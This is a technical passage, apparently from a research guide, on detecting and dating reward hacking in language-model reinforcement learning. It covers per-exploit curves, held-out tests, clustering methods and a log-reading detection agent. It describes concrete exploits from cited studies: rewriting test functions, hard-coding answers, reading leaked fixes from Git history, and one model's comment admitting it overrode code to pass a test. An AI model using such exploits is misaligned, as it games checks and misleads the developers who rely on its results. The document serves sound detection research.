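Splitting the rollouts by exploit makes each curve noisier, but it enlarges the jumps by more. Suppose one exploit is possible in a tenth of 256 rollouts and its rate jumps from 0% to 100%. The aggregate rises by 10 points, about three times its standard error of 3.1 points. The exploit's own curve rises by 100 points, about ten times its standard error of 10 points. In general, for an exploit that is possible in a share w of the rollouts, splitting multiplies the jump by 1/w but the noise by only 1/√w, so the ratio of jump to noise grows by a factor of 1/√w. The gain is greatest for exploits that are possible in few rollouts, which are also the hardest to see in the aggregate.

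This calculation assumes that the developer splits the rollouts into categories that match the exploits. If they don't match, each curve mixes several exploits, and the developer gets the extra noise without the larger jumps. Testing more curves also produces more false alarms. With fifty exploits and ten comparisons between neighbouring checkpoints for each, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 25 jumps by chance.

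### A measurement plan for a 20-step ramp

Suppose a developer wants to tell a 20-step ramp from a slow 100-step drift, in a 400-step run with ten known exploits. A simple test is to measure the largest rise in each exploit's rate between neighbouring checkpoints. If the ramp and the drift are both straight lines from 0% to 100%, the checkpoint spacing determines how much their largest rises differ.

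The developer can put the cutoff halfway between the two values and choose enough attempts to keep each value three standard errors from the cutoff. The standard error of a difference between two rates, each measured on n independent attempts, is at most √(0.5/n). If the gap between the two values is g, the required number of attempts is

n = 18/g²

| Checkpoint spacing | Largest rise, 20-step ramp | Largest rise, 100-step drift | Attempts per exploit at each checkpoint | Attempts per exploit in the whole run |
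|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 25 points | 5 points | 450 | 36,450 |
| 10 steps | 50 points | 10 points | 113 | 4,633 |
| 20 steps | at least 50 points | 20 points | 200 | 4,200 |
| 50 steps | at least 50 points | 50 points | can't guarantee separation | |

Very close checkpoints waste attempts because the rate changes little from one to the next. With checkpoints 50 steps apart, no number of attempts is guaranteed to distinguish a 20-step ramp from the slow drift, because a ramp that straddles a checkpoint can produce the same 50-point rise. Testing every 20 steps takes slightly fewer attempts in total than testing every 10, but testing every 10 locates each onset to within 10 steps. A sensible choice is to test every 10 steps, or half the length of the ramp, with about 120 attempts per exploit.

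With a test before training begins, that makes 41 checkpoints and 49,200 attempts for the ten exploits. Training produces 102,400 rollouts at 256 per step, so the tests would increase generation by almost half. The developer can cut the number of attempts to about 17,500 by saving a checkpoint every 10 steps but first testing only every fifth one. Wherever an exploit's rate has risen, the developer then tests the four saved checkpoints in between, or the eight on both sides if the rise spans a tested checkpoint. This schedule could miss an exploit that appears and disappears between two of the initial tests.

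The 120 attempts should be on 120 different tasks if possible. Ten attempts on each of 12 tasks, with a correlation of 0.3 between attempts at the same task, would provide only about as much information as 32 independent attempts. Using the same tasks at every checkpoint also helps, because differences in difficulty largely cancel when the developer compares checkpoints.

This plan can show when the hacking rate climbed, but not when the discovery that started the climb happened. Finding no hacks in 120 attempts is still consistent with a hacking rate of up to 2.5%, and at that rate a training step with 32 rollouts on suitable tasks would contain at least one hack more often than not.

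## Hacking rates on training tasks and on held-out tasks

A developer can measure hacking on training tasks or on held-out tasks. The training curve shows how often the model uses exploits that earn reward in training. Training already produces the rollouts, so the curve can have a point at every step, but each step uses different tasks. The held-out curve shows how much of the hacking carries over to tasks outside training. These tasks stay the same throughout the run, so changes in the task mix can't move the curve. But every point requires extra rollouts, so developers usually test only some checkpoints.

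The weighted sum for the aggregate rate works for held-out tasks too:

held-out rate at step t = Σₖ vₖ · qₖ(t)

Here vₖ is the share of held-out tasks in which exploit k is possible, and qₖ(t) is the share of attempts at those tasks in which the model uses it. Unlike the training weight wₖ(t), vₖ is constant. It is zero for any exploit that the held-out tasks don't allow.

### One discovery, four pairs of curves

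Suppose a model goes from never using an exploit to using it whenever it can, on both training and held-out tasks. Whether the hacking rate jumps on each set then depends only on which tasks allow the exploit.

| Where the exploit is possible | Share of training rollouts | Share of held-out tasks | Rise in training curve | Rise in held-out curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and held-out tasks | 20% | 20% | 20 points | 20 points |
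| Training tasks only | 20% | 0% | 20 points | none |
| Held-out tasks only | 0% | 20% | none | 20 points |
| Very few tasks of either kind | 1% | 1% | 1 point | 1 point |

A developer can learn little about transfer from the hacking-rate curves for training and held-out tasks until they know which tasks make each exploit possible. Factors other than access to an exploit can also affect each pair of curves.

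### Jumps on both curves

If the hacking rate jumps on both training and held-out tasks, the model can probably use what it learned outside its training problems. How far this conclusion extends depends on the held-out tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b for 50 steps in coding environments that it could hack, then tested it on three held-out sets. Two came from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the task description, so no correct solution can pass and every pass counts as a hack.

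On the short programming problems of Impossible-LiveCodeBench, the hacking rate rose from 3% to 38%. It rose only slightly on Impossible-SWEbench, which uses issues from real software repositories, and on School of Reward Hacks, a set of mostly non-coding tasks whose prompts state a grading rule that is easy to game. The model already hacked often on those tasks before training. A developer with only one of these test sets could have concluded, depending on which one, that the hacking transferred strongly or hardly at all.

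Training and held-out curves that rise together can also separate later. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports this for task success, not hacking. The researchers trained agents to gain administrator rights on Linux systems and tested them every 100 steps with 100 held-out runs. With the simplest reward, held-out success peaked at 88% and fell to 83% by step 1,000, while training success stayed high. A five-point fall could be chance, but held-out success fell under all four rewards they tried. An exploit could likewise become so specialised to the training tasks that the held-out hacking rate falls while the training rate stays high.

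### A jump in training only

Some exploits work in only one training environment. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning run with many environments, reports several leaks that could lead to such exploits. SWE-Gym exposed the official fix in the repository's history, SWE-rebench V2 returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, and the MiMo coding environment left reference solutions on a branch inside the sandbox. A model that learned to use the leaked test names would gain nothing on a benchmark without such feedback. The hacking rate on held-out tasks would stay flat even though part of the training reward no longer measured real work.

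A held-out curve can also stay flat at zero because the test set lacks the access an exploit needs, even though the model would use the exploit if it could. In *Maco-RL* (2026), models retrieved fixes from Git history or recovered the target code from existing copies, both in training and in tests on SWE-bench Verified and FeatureBench. On one Django task, the model used "git show" to find the fix and then changed the target function. The researchers removed the revealing history and leftover copies of the code. This makes the benchmarks better measures of coding ability, but a model that learned those exploits in training can no longer use them there.

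Broken test items have a similar effect. Khursheed and colleagues removed 120 of the 696 Impossible-SWEbench tasks because the altered test files were faulty, and some didn't compile. A model is unlikely to pass such tests, so most of these tasks would have counted as free of hacking. If none of them could produce a hack, leaving them in would have lowered a true rate of 40% to a measured rate of about 33%.

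Hacking rates on training and held-out tasks can differ because the prompts differ, even when the tasks are alike. In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompt telling models that they could override the test function. The models hacked almost every time with that sentence and almost never after the researchers removed it. The low rate was accurate for the prompt without the sentence, but it didn't mean that the models had failed to learn the exploit.

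### A jump on held-out tasks only

Hacking can increase on new tasks even when the training data contains no hacks. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with one incorrect test case and a prompt that encouraged it to pass the tests by any means. They then fine-tuned the model on only the 146 honest solutions, without the encouraging prompt. Afterward, the model hacked more often on new problems of the same kind.

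The solutions were honest, but half of the reasoning traces behind them mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. The researchers conclude that training on this reasoning encouraged hacking. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less after training on the same data. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning, and the researchers don't think this mechanism explains why leading models hack.

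*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related change during reinforcement learning. During part of o3's training, successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments, while on alignment tests outside training, the share of responses in which the model showed awareness of such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This was an increase in reasoning about evaluation rather than in hacking, but a curve of successful hacks in training would not have shown it.

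### No jump on either curve

Flat hacking-rate curves on both training and held-out tasks are good evidence against hacking only if many tasks allow exploits and the detector catches them. Countdown-Code, the arithmetic environment of Khalifa and colleagues, meets both conditions, since every rollout allows a hack and the hidden check catches every successful one. The researchers trained eight models there with reinforcement learning alone, and only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to hack. The flat curves of the other six are therefore much stronger evidence against hacking than flat curves would be in an environment where 1% of tasks allow an exploit.

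### From Countdown-Code to HumanEval

Before reinforcement learning, Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which were hacks. The models' hacking rates still started near zero, but several climbed within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. The published curves use a rolling average, so the actual increases may have been steeper.

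To see whether the hacking carried over to HumanEval's Python problems, the researchers showed three models up to three test cases per problem and hid the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's hacking rate rose from 4% before any training to 41% after reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 3% to 38%. Both increases include the effect of fine-tuning, while Qwen3-8B's rise from 3% to 17% came during reinforcement learning alone. On harder LeetCode problems, the final rates were only 10% to 14%.

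The researchers tested at only three stages, so the numbers don't show whether hacking on HumanEval jumped when hacking on the puzzles did or climbed slowly after the puzzle curve levelled off.

The exploit also changed. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the test function on the puzzles, but hard-coded answers to the visible tests on HumanEval. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that models generalise a disposition to exploit rewards, not a particular technique. However, their HumanEval detector, a GPT-5-nano monitor, looked for copied test values and hard-coded results, not rewritten test functions, so the measured rate doesn't show whether the models also tried to rewrite the test function there.

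One HumanEval answer suggests that the two techniques may not be entirely separate. On the puzzles, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to override the test. When asked on HumanEval for a function that finds a number's largest proper divisor, it wrote one that always returned 1 and added a comment that this overrode the implementation to make the test pass.

The HumanEval rate also has a different denominator, since it is the share of hacks among solutions that pass the visible tests rather than among all attempts. This prevents a model that fails every problem from appearing honest, but the rate can rise without any increase in hacks. If 4 of the passing solutions are hacks, the rate is 5% when 80 of 100 solutions pass and 10% when only 40 pass. A drop in passing solutions alone is unlikely to explain Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's tenfold rise, because the number passing would have had to fall by about 90%.

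### Exploits outside the training set

To test whether exploits transfer from one kind to another, EleutherAI fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B both found about 35%. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS 20B still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen 3 32B did so in under 5%.

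With the instruction, the test mainly measured which hacks the models could find, while results without it also depended on whether the models tended to look for hacks. A developer who tested only with the instruction would have thought the two models equally prone to hacking, although one hacked at least five times as often as the other without it.

Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked. Exceptions included replacing functionality with a mock, which both models managed only after fine-tuning. So when a model's hacking rate rises on kinds of exploit it wasn't trained on, it may simply have become more willing or better able to use exploits it already knew.

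These results may also help explain why, in EleutherAI's earlier reinforcement learning experiments, Qwen 3 models learned to hack very slowly unless the prompt asked them to. EleutherAI suspects that the models don't readily generalize hacking from one coding problem to another. If so, each rewarded hack would do little to encourage hacks on the next problem. The comparison is loose because those experiments focused on the 8B and 14B models, not the 32B one.

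### The resolution of a held-out curve

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs and mathematical proofs that the programs meet their specifications. They logged the training reward at every step and tested the models on held-out tasks every five steps. They measured the share of programs that passed verification rather than a hacking rate, but the same limits apply to both.

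The held-out sets contained 58 to 129 tasks. One task accounts for 1.7 percentage points in the smallest set and 0.8 in the largest, so a one-point change represents only one or two tasks. Testing every five steps would give about four measurements during a 20-step ramp, but an exploit possible in only two of the 58 tasks could raise the curve by at most 3.4 percentage points.

A small fixed set can also miss an exploit. If an exploit is possible in 1% of tasks, a random set of 58 has about a 56% chance of containing no such tasks, and a set of 129 has a 27% chance. Testing more checkpoints doesn't help, because every test uses the same tasks. Training eventually reaches tasks that allow the exploit, even if the held-out set has none. For code generation on the DafnyBench benchmark, the largest model trained on 16 to 32 of 626 problems per step, so it went through all of them every 20 to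 40 steps.

The method of choosing words can also create a gap between training and held-out hacking rates. Ma and colleagues sampled responses at random in training but always took the most probable next word in held-out tests. In Countdown-Code, the same Qwen2.5-7B model had a hacking rate of 85.0% with random sampling and 96.3% without it. A developer comparing the training and held-out curves could mistake such a difference for an effect of the tasks.

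### What to state beside a curve

A reader needs to know the task set, the available exploits, the prompt, the detector, the denominator and the test schedule. Labels for the two measurements by Khalifa and colleagues could read as follows.

| | Countdown-Code | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Arithmetic puzzles | Python problems outside training |
| Exploits covered | Changing the puzzle or rewriting its test | Hard-coding answers to visible tests |
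| Prompt | Gives two files and says that reward requires a passing test | Uses the same format and also ties reward to a passing test |
| Detector | Exact check against the original puzzle | GPT-5-nano monitor |
| Denominator | All attempts | Solutions that pass the visible tests |
| Schedule | Throughout reinforcement learning | Three stages |

The prompt row shows a limit of the transfer result, since an ordinary request for code that doesn't mention reward might produce fewer hacks. The detector row matters because human annotators agreed with the monitor on only 75% to 96% of the HumanEval answers they checked, depending on the model and stage.

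Developers can check whether a hacking rate near zero on held-out tasks is misleading by telling the model to exploit those tasks, as EleutherAI did. If the model succeeds only when told to, the tasks allow the exploit and the low rate reflects how the model behaves under the ordinary prompt. If it fails even when told to, the developer should try a known working exploit by hand to see whether the tasks allow it or the model lacks the skill.

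## How to recover individual exploit discoveries from training records

A developer who has kept the rollouts from a training run can often work out afterwards when the model discovered each exploit. If the hacks are labelled, this mostly requires counting them. If they aren't, the developer can look for groups of tasks that change together or have another model search the logs. All of these methods can also produce apparent jumps that never happened.

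### Logging each exploit

The simplest method starts with each rollout's text, training step, prompt, reward and advantage. For every prompt at every step, Deng and colleagues save the rollout text, the reward and a label of "hack", "correct" or "other". A developer can separate exploits by replacing the "hack" label with the names of the exploits used and recording which exploits each task allows. The developer can then calculate each exploit's rate.

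The developer dates a discovery by finding the first rewarded use of the exploit that changed the weights. Suppose the log for one exploit begins as follows, with 16 rollouts per prompt.

| Step | Reward for the hack | Rest of the group | Advantage | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | All earn 0 | 0 | Failed attempt |
| 31 | 1 | All earn 1 | 0 | Rewarded, but no effect on the weights |
| 44 | 1 | All earn 0 | 3.9 | Discovery |

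The running count of distinct exploits goes up by one at step 44. Plotted next to the per-exploit rates, this count shows how fast the model is finding new exploits, including those it still rarely uses.

Ordinary logs may not show whether a hack earned the reward. *BenchShield* (2026), a study of hacking by AI agents on benchmarks, found hacks in 314 of 456 recorded attempts at tasks. The median first try at a hack came 60% of the way through an attempt, and the median first success 76% of the way through. For almost all of the tries, the benchmark's own records did not show whether the hack had reached the reward, so the study recommends adding instrumentation to record this.

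One rollout may also need several labels, because a log that allows only one would omit some discoveries. In 80 of those 314 attempts, the agent used more than one independent exploit. *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a collection of 3,632 exploit trajectories, gives each trajectory one or more categories.

The running count is very sensitive to false positives because a single wrong label can create a discovery. With batches of 256 rollouts, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of them will report a false hack about every four steps, so a rare exploit will almost always seem to start too early. Reading the first few rollouts flagged for each exploit can prevent this. Lyu and colleagues apply a strict rule to 200 test outputs every 10 steps, counting an output only if it matches a known pattern, gives a wrong answer and is still accepted by the judge. This shows when a pattern spreads but will usually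 miss its first use in training.

People can label hacks fairly consistently if they know what to look for. In the study by Wang and colleagues, five authors rated a planted feature as absent, weak or dominant in 120 responses, without knowing which training step each response came from. All five agreed on 85 responses, and on 34 of the other 35 their ratings differed by only one level.

### Aligning curves at their onsets

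A developer who has a curve for each exploit can find the typical shape of a ramp by shifting every curve so that its onset falls at step 0, then averaging them. In the earlier example of ten exploits with onsets 20 steps apart, the ordinary average takes about 160 steps to climb from 10% to 90%, while the aligned average takes 22 steps, the same as each individual exploit.

Psychologists call this a backward learning curve, because they look back from the point where each learner met a criterion. Smith and Ell applied the method to two experiments in which people learned to sort images by a rule. They set the criterion at 83% correct, sustained over many blocks of six trials. In both experiments, accuracy rose from near chance to near perfect between one block and the next, a gain of about 40 percentage points.

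However, aligning records can create a jump where there was none. Suppose a model hacks with a constant probability of 50%, and an analyst aligns many records at the first run of three hacks. Every record then has hacks at the three attempts in the run and an honest attempt just before them, since otherwise the run would have started earlier. The average hacking rate jumps from 0% to 100%, although the model never changed. The average is about 46% two attempts before the run and returns to 50% immediately after it.

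Smith and Ell found the same artefact in ALCOVE, a model of human category learning whose accuracy improves gradually. Its aligned curve appeared to leap at the criterion. They then switched off the model's learning just before that point and tested it on many new trials. Its accuracy was already above 90%, so the leap came almost entirely from the alignment. They couldn't run this test on their human participants, so they simulated 676 combinations of ability before and after the criterion. Only a real change of about 40 points or more produced a leap as large as the one they had observed in the participants.

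Developers can test the saved checkpoints on either side of an onset with fresh samples. If they have no checkpoints close enough, they can randomly split each step's prompts in half, use one half to find the onset, and plot only the other. When the hacking rate is a constant 50%, the plotted half stays at 50%. Splitting by prompt keeps an unusual prompt from affecting both halves.

An aligned average also leaves out every exploit that never reached the threshold, so anyone reporting the average should say how many were left out.

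### Comparing a step, a logistic curve and a straight line

Another way to test for a jump is to fit several curves to one exploit's rate, using the number of attempts and hacks at each checkpoint, and compare the fits. A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its starting height and slope. A step has three: the rate before the change, the rate after it and the time of the change. A logistic curve adds a fourth, its steepness.

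A curve with more adjustable numbers can fit noise better, so the comparison needs a penalty. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k·ln(n) − 2·ln(L)

where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of attempts and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted curve. Lower is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as very strong evidence.

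Suppose a developer tests an exploit every 10 steps from step 0 to step 200, making 120 independent attempts each time. The true rate follows the logistic ramp from the ten-exploit example, with its onset at step 100. The table shows roughly how the other two curves would compare with the logistic one on average.

| Curve | Adjustable numbers | Difference in −2·ln(L) | Difference in penalty | Difference in BIC |
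|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Step | 3 | +368 | −8 | +360 |
| Straight line | 2 | +1,096 | −16 | +1,080 |

The logistic curve scores much better here, but the result depends on when the checkpoints were saved. If they were 50 training steps apart and the onset fell midway between two of them, the measured rate would go from about 0.7% to 99.3% in one interval. A step function would then fit as well as the logistic curve and score better because of its smaller penalty. So when a step function scores better, the developer can conclude only that most of the rise happened between two checkpoints.

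A better fit from the logistic curve doesn't establish a jump, because a slow logistic curve can be nearly straight. The fitted steepness r is more informative because it determines how long the rise takes. The climb from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r steps, which is 22 steps when r is 0.2 and 220 when r is 0.02. If several attempts share a prompt, the formula used to compare the curves overstates the evidence, because those attempts aren't independent.

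A straight-line fit alone can't reveal a jump. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) fitted a line to the model's error on each token during pretraining and sorted tokens by whether the error was rising, falling or flat. This was enough for their purpose, though about 40% of tokens fitted none of these categories. But a token whose error dropped suddenly and one whose error fell steadily could both have a significant downward slope.

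### Clustering tasks without labels

Without labels, a developer can group tasks whose curves change at the same time, assuming the same exploit caused the change. This requires a separate curve for each task, which training rollouts rarely provide because the model may see a task only a few times. The developer can instead take a fixed set of recorded hacks and calculate the probability that each saved checkpoint assigns to them. This gives every hack a score that changes smoothly from one checkpoint to the next, without any new sampling.

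In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) developed this kind of clustering for ordinary next-token prediction. They start from each example's loss curve, which tracks the model's prediction error on that example during training. Clustering these curves can fail when an example needs several skills that the model learns at different times. It can also put two skills in one cluster if the model learns them at the same time.

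To separate such skills, the researchers split each example's loss according to how the weights moved. They call the method Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation, or POLCA. A model's weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and each stretch of training moves that point. At regular intervals, POLCA finds the direction in which the slope of the average loss changes fastest, at right angles to the directions it already has. For each example and each direction, it then calculates

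change in loss ≈ slope of the example's loss in that direction × distance the weights moved in that direction

plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these changes over training gives each example one curve per direction. If movement in one direction reduces an example's loss early and movement in another reduces it late, the two drops now appear on different curves. POLCA discards directions that didn't reduce the average loss overall, then clusters the curves separately for each remaining direction.

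One test of POLCA used a model with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each digit of the answer requires the model to add the right pair of digits, and some also require it to carry a 1. The loss curves differed by digit position, so clustering the plain losses largely recovered the positions, but not the carrying skill. Even the cluster with the highest share of carries was only 51% carries. The best POLCA cluster was 97% carries and included 74% of the relevant carries.

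| Method | Share of the richest cluster that was carries | Clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | 51% | 0% |
| Changes along individual weights | 79% | 2% |
| POLCA with random directions | 90% | 3% |
| POLCA | 97% | 36% |

The comparison with plain loss overstates POLCA's advantage, because POLCA clusters the examples once for each of up to 50 directions and so has more chances to produce a cluster rich in carries. Even random directions reached 90%. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose the directions and clustering settings partly because these worked well on this arithmetic task.

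The last column needs care too. A breakthrough starts at the point where the curve f accelerates most, that is, at the step t with the largest value of

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

with Δ set to 100 steps. It counts as hidden if this point comes, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss has levelled off. But every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, including a noisy straight line. The column therefore shows how many clusters bend most sharply late in training, not how sharp the bends are.

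POLCA also identified grammatical patterns in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Larger models would be harder to analyse because the method needs frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation. It is still unclear whether it can separate exploits in reinforcement learning.

A developer can also cluster the actions in rollouts instead of the changes in their scores. *Hodoscope* (2026) compared about 26,000 actions that GPT-5 took on impossible coding tasks with about 7,000 on the original, solvable ones. Several clusters appeared only on the impossible tasks, including edits to the tests, code for special cases, and hidden variables that gamed the evaluation. These clusters could supply the labels for a per-exploit log.

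Clustering rollouts can separate individual exploits only if there are enough clusters. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) groups rollouts by the weight changes they would produce, but allows only two groups, which an expert labels as hacking or not hacking. That can be enough for an aggregate rate, but it puts every exploit into the same group. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) gives a language model a cluster of rollouts at once and asks it to describe any hacks in its own words. A second model then matches the descriptions to a list of known exploits.

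### An agent that reads the logs

Wang and colleagues built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It receives each rollout's step, prompt, response and total score, along with the grading criteria, but not the clean score or the bonus for the planted feature. It can read rollouts, check for common signs of hacking, run its own Python code and track hypotheses. It reports an onset step with supporting evidence, or no hacking if the evidence supports none of its hypotheses.

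The agent typically samples the whole run, picks a suspicious feature, measures how common that feature is at several steps, and then searches more closely around the steps where it starts to become more common. The researchers tested the agent on the six runs where hacking took hold and compared its answers with the reference onsets and with the intervals from their 12 threshold combinations. They also tested other detectors, including Claude Code, a general coding agent that they ran with several language models.

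| Detector | Runs with an alert | Average distance from onset | Average distance from interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection Agent, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 20 steps | 2 steps |
| Detection Agent, Qwen3.5-397B | 6 of 6 | 28 steps | 3 steps |
| Claude Code, Qwen3.5-plus | 6 of 6 | 33 steps | 13 steps |
| Claude Code, Sonnet | 6 of 6 | 45 steps | 14 steps |
| Claude Code, Opus | 6 of 6 | 46 steps | 37 steps |
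| Claude Code, Haiku | 6 of 6 | 70 steps | 55 steps |
| Fixed monitor | 3 of 6 | 72 steps | 57 steps |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 3 of 6 | 100 steps | 85 steps |

The averages for the two monitors cover only the runs in which they raised an alert. The fairest comparison is between the Detection Agent and Claude Code when both use Qwen3.5-plus, and there the Detection Agent was closer on both measures. Most of its error came from the slow-spreading format bonus, whose onset it placed 82 steps after the reference step but still inside the interval. Analysing a run cost about $0.05 with the Detection Agent and about $1.56 with Claude Code using Opus.

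The agent was better at identifying when hacks began than at naming them. On the HealthBench run with the word bonus, it placed the onset at step 86, five steps before the reference. It called the exploit "length inflation", although its evidence included the rewarded phrase "feel free". A developer could use its onset estimates to decide which rollouts to read, but should check its labels before logging them.

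In an early version with a different model, the agent looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run with the word bonus. It recognised the hacking but dated its start to step 631, although it actually began around step 116. Allowing more tool calls generally helped, though not in every run.

All six runs contained hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted feature, so the results don't show whether the agent can separate ten exploits that start at different times, which it would have to do to explain a smooth aggregate curve.

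### Sharp scores from gradual change

Even a well-measured jump can come from the choice of score. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly in larger language models. Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

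pᴸ

If a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five tokens of an answer right rises from 3% to 59%, assuming the tokens are independent. A score that gives credit only for a perfect answer can therefore rise sharply while the model improves steadily on each token.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with GPT-3 models. The apparent jumps disappeared when they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers. With more test questions, the smaller models, which had seemed to score zero, turned out to be above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed sudden abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring methods.

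Checkpoints from a single training run can also reveal gradual improvement. Xia and colleagues examined six BIG-Bench tasks on which models had seemed to improve suddenly with size. Accuracy rose gradually over training, although it fluctuated a lot between checkpoints.

The same argument applies to exploits that need several actions. Suppose a hack takes four independent actions, and the probability of each rises linearly from 10% to 90% over 200 steps. The rate of complete hacks is only 6% after 100 steps, then climbs to 66% over the next 100. This faster rise is real and matters in practice, since the grader rewards only complete hacks, but it doesn't show that the model learned anything suddenly. Plotting the rate of each action separately would show the steady change in each.

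Thresholds can have an even stronger effect. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that the share of cases above a fixed threshold can change sharply while the underlying score changes smoothly. Tests in which the model always gives its most probable response create such a threshold. If a model has two possible responses to a prompt and the probability of the hack rises slowly from 40% to 60%, random sampling shows a slow rise, but the most probable response switches from honest to hacking in a single step.

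Later studies found that some sudden changes still appear when a different score is used. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) tested three models throughout pretraining. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed at the chance level of 25% until the pretraining loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The probability of the correct answer, a continuous score, began to rise at about the same point. Du and colleagues describe the improvement after that point as gradual, so their result is better evidence for a delayed start than for a jump.

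*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* provides stronger evidence for distinct outcomes. The researchers reset the final layers of a small Qwen2.5 model 80 times with different random seeds, then trained each copy on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. The results fell into a successful and an unsuccessful group, even when measured by a continuous loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that they formed a single cluster (p < 0.001). The probability of success changed gradually with model size, so a developer who trained only one model of each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

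The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also criticises the 2023 paper's measure of suddenness. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% at four model sizes get a value of 8.5, below that paper's threshold for a sudden ability, even though the final jump is 70 points. The metric objection is therefore a reason to test each jump, but it can't rule out all jumps in advance.

### Checking a jump before reporting it

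A developer can find out how often an analysis produces false jumps by running it on artificial data that contain no jumps. The developer fits a slow, smooth curve to the real record and uses it to generate 1,000 artificial records with the same checkpoints, tasks and number of attempts. The developer then runs the whole analysis on each one, including smoothing, alignment and model comparison. If the analysis finds a jump in 200 of the 1,000, a jump in the real data is weak evidence of a real one. Running the analysis on artificial records with known jumps shows how many real jumps it would miss.

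For a known exploit, the developer should also replace the share of complete hacks with the log-probability of a recorded hack, or with the rate of each action the exploit requires. If the rate of complete hacks jumps but these scores rise steadily, the jump probably comes from counting only complete hacks. If they all bend sharply at the same step, a sudden change in the model is more likely. *From Approximation to Emergence* also recommends checking whether a jump survives a different prompt and a different subset of the data, and whether a mechanism inside the model explains it.

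Searching training records for sudden jumps in the hacking rate tends to pick out jumps that sampling noise has exaggerated. The developer can check for this by sampling new attempts from the checkpoints before and after the jump and measuring the rate again. If a jump from 10% to 60% shrinks to one from 30% to 40%, most of the original jump was noise.

### When the rollouts are gone

If checkpoints were saved, a developer can still sample from them to estimate the rate of each exploit at those steps, including exploits that nobody had thought of during training. The developer can't tell from these new samples which training rollout first earned a reward for an exploit, or on which prompt. Training again with the same settings may not reproduce the original discoveries.

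If the developer kept labels but not text, it can still plot a curve for each exploit on the original list, but it can't label newly recognised exploits or correct a detector's mistakes. If it kept only the total reward, it can't recover even the aggregate hacking rate.

Saving the text of all 102,400 rollouts from a 400-step run would take only about 0.8 gigabytes before compression, at 8 kilobytes per rollout.

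## Separate exploits or a growing general tendency to hack

The model may have come across each exploit separately, become more inclined to cheat in general, or learned something from the first few exploits that made the rest easier to find. Knowing when the model first used each exploit isn't enough to tell which of these happened. The explanation affects what the model is likely to do with an exploit nobody has listed.

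### Three accounts of one curve

In the first account, the model collects separate exploits. Each has its own starting rate and earns its own reward, and learning one does nothing for the others. In the second, training raises a single general tendency, θ(t), which lifts every exploit at once:

log-odds of exploit k = aₖ + θ(t)

The constant aₖ is higher for exploits that are easier or more obvious. The third account is a mixture in which the model discovers exploits one at a time, but each discovery makes the remaining ones more likely. (The simulator of Deng and colleagues includes effects like this between prompts that share a loophole.)

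All three accounts can produce the same aggregate curve, and the first two can also produce the same curve for every exploit. If θ(t) rises by 0.2 per step and the constants aₖ are spaced 4 apart, a general tendency produces exactly the ten curves from the earlier example, whose onsets are 20 steps apart. So a general tendency makes exploits take off at the same time only if they start out about equally likely.

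Repeating the run or changing the training tasks gives the accounts more chance to disagree.

| Test | Separate exploits | One general tendency | Early finds help later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets in repeated runs | Independent of each other | All early or all late together | A late first onset delays the rest |
| Closing one loophole before training | No effect on other exploits | Little effect on other exploits | Later discoveries come later |
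| Exploits that training never rewards | Stay rare | Rise along with the others | Rise after each discovery |

The exploits in these tests should be possible on different tasks. Exploits on the same task compete, as in the experiments of Lyu and colleagues, so their onsets depend on each other even without a general tendency to hack.

### Gaps between discoveries

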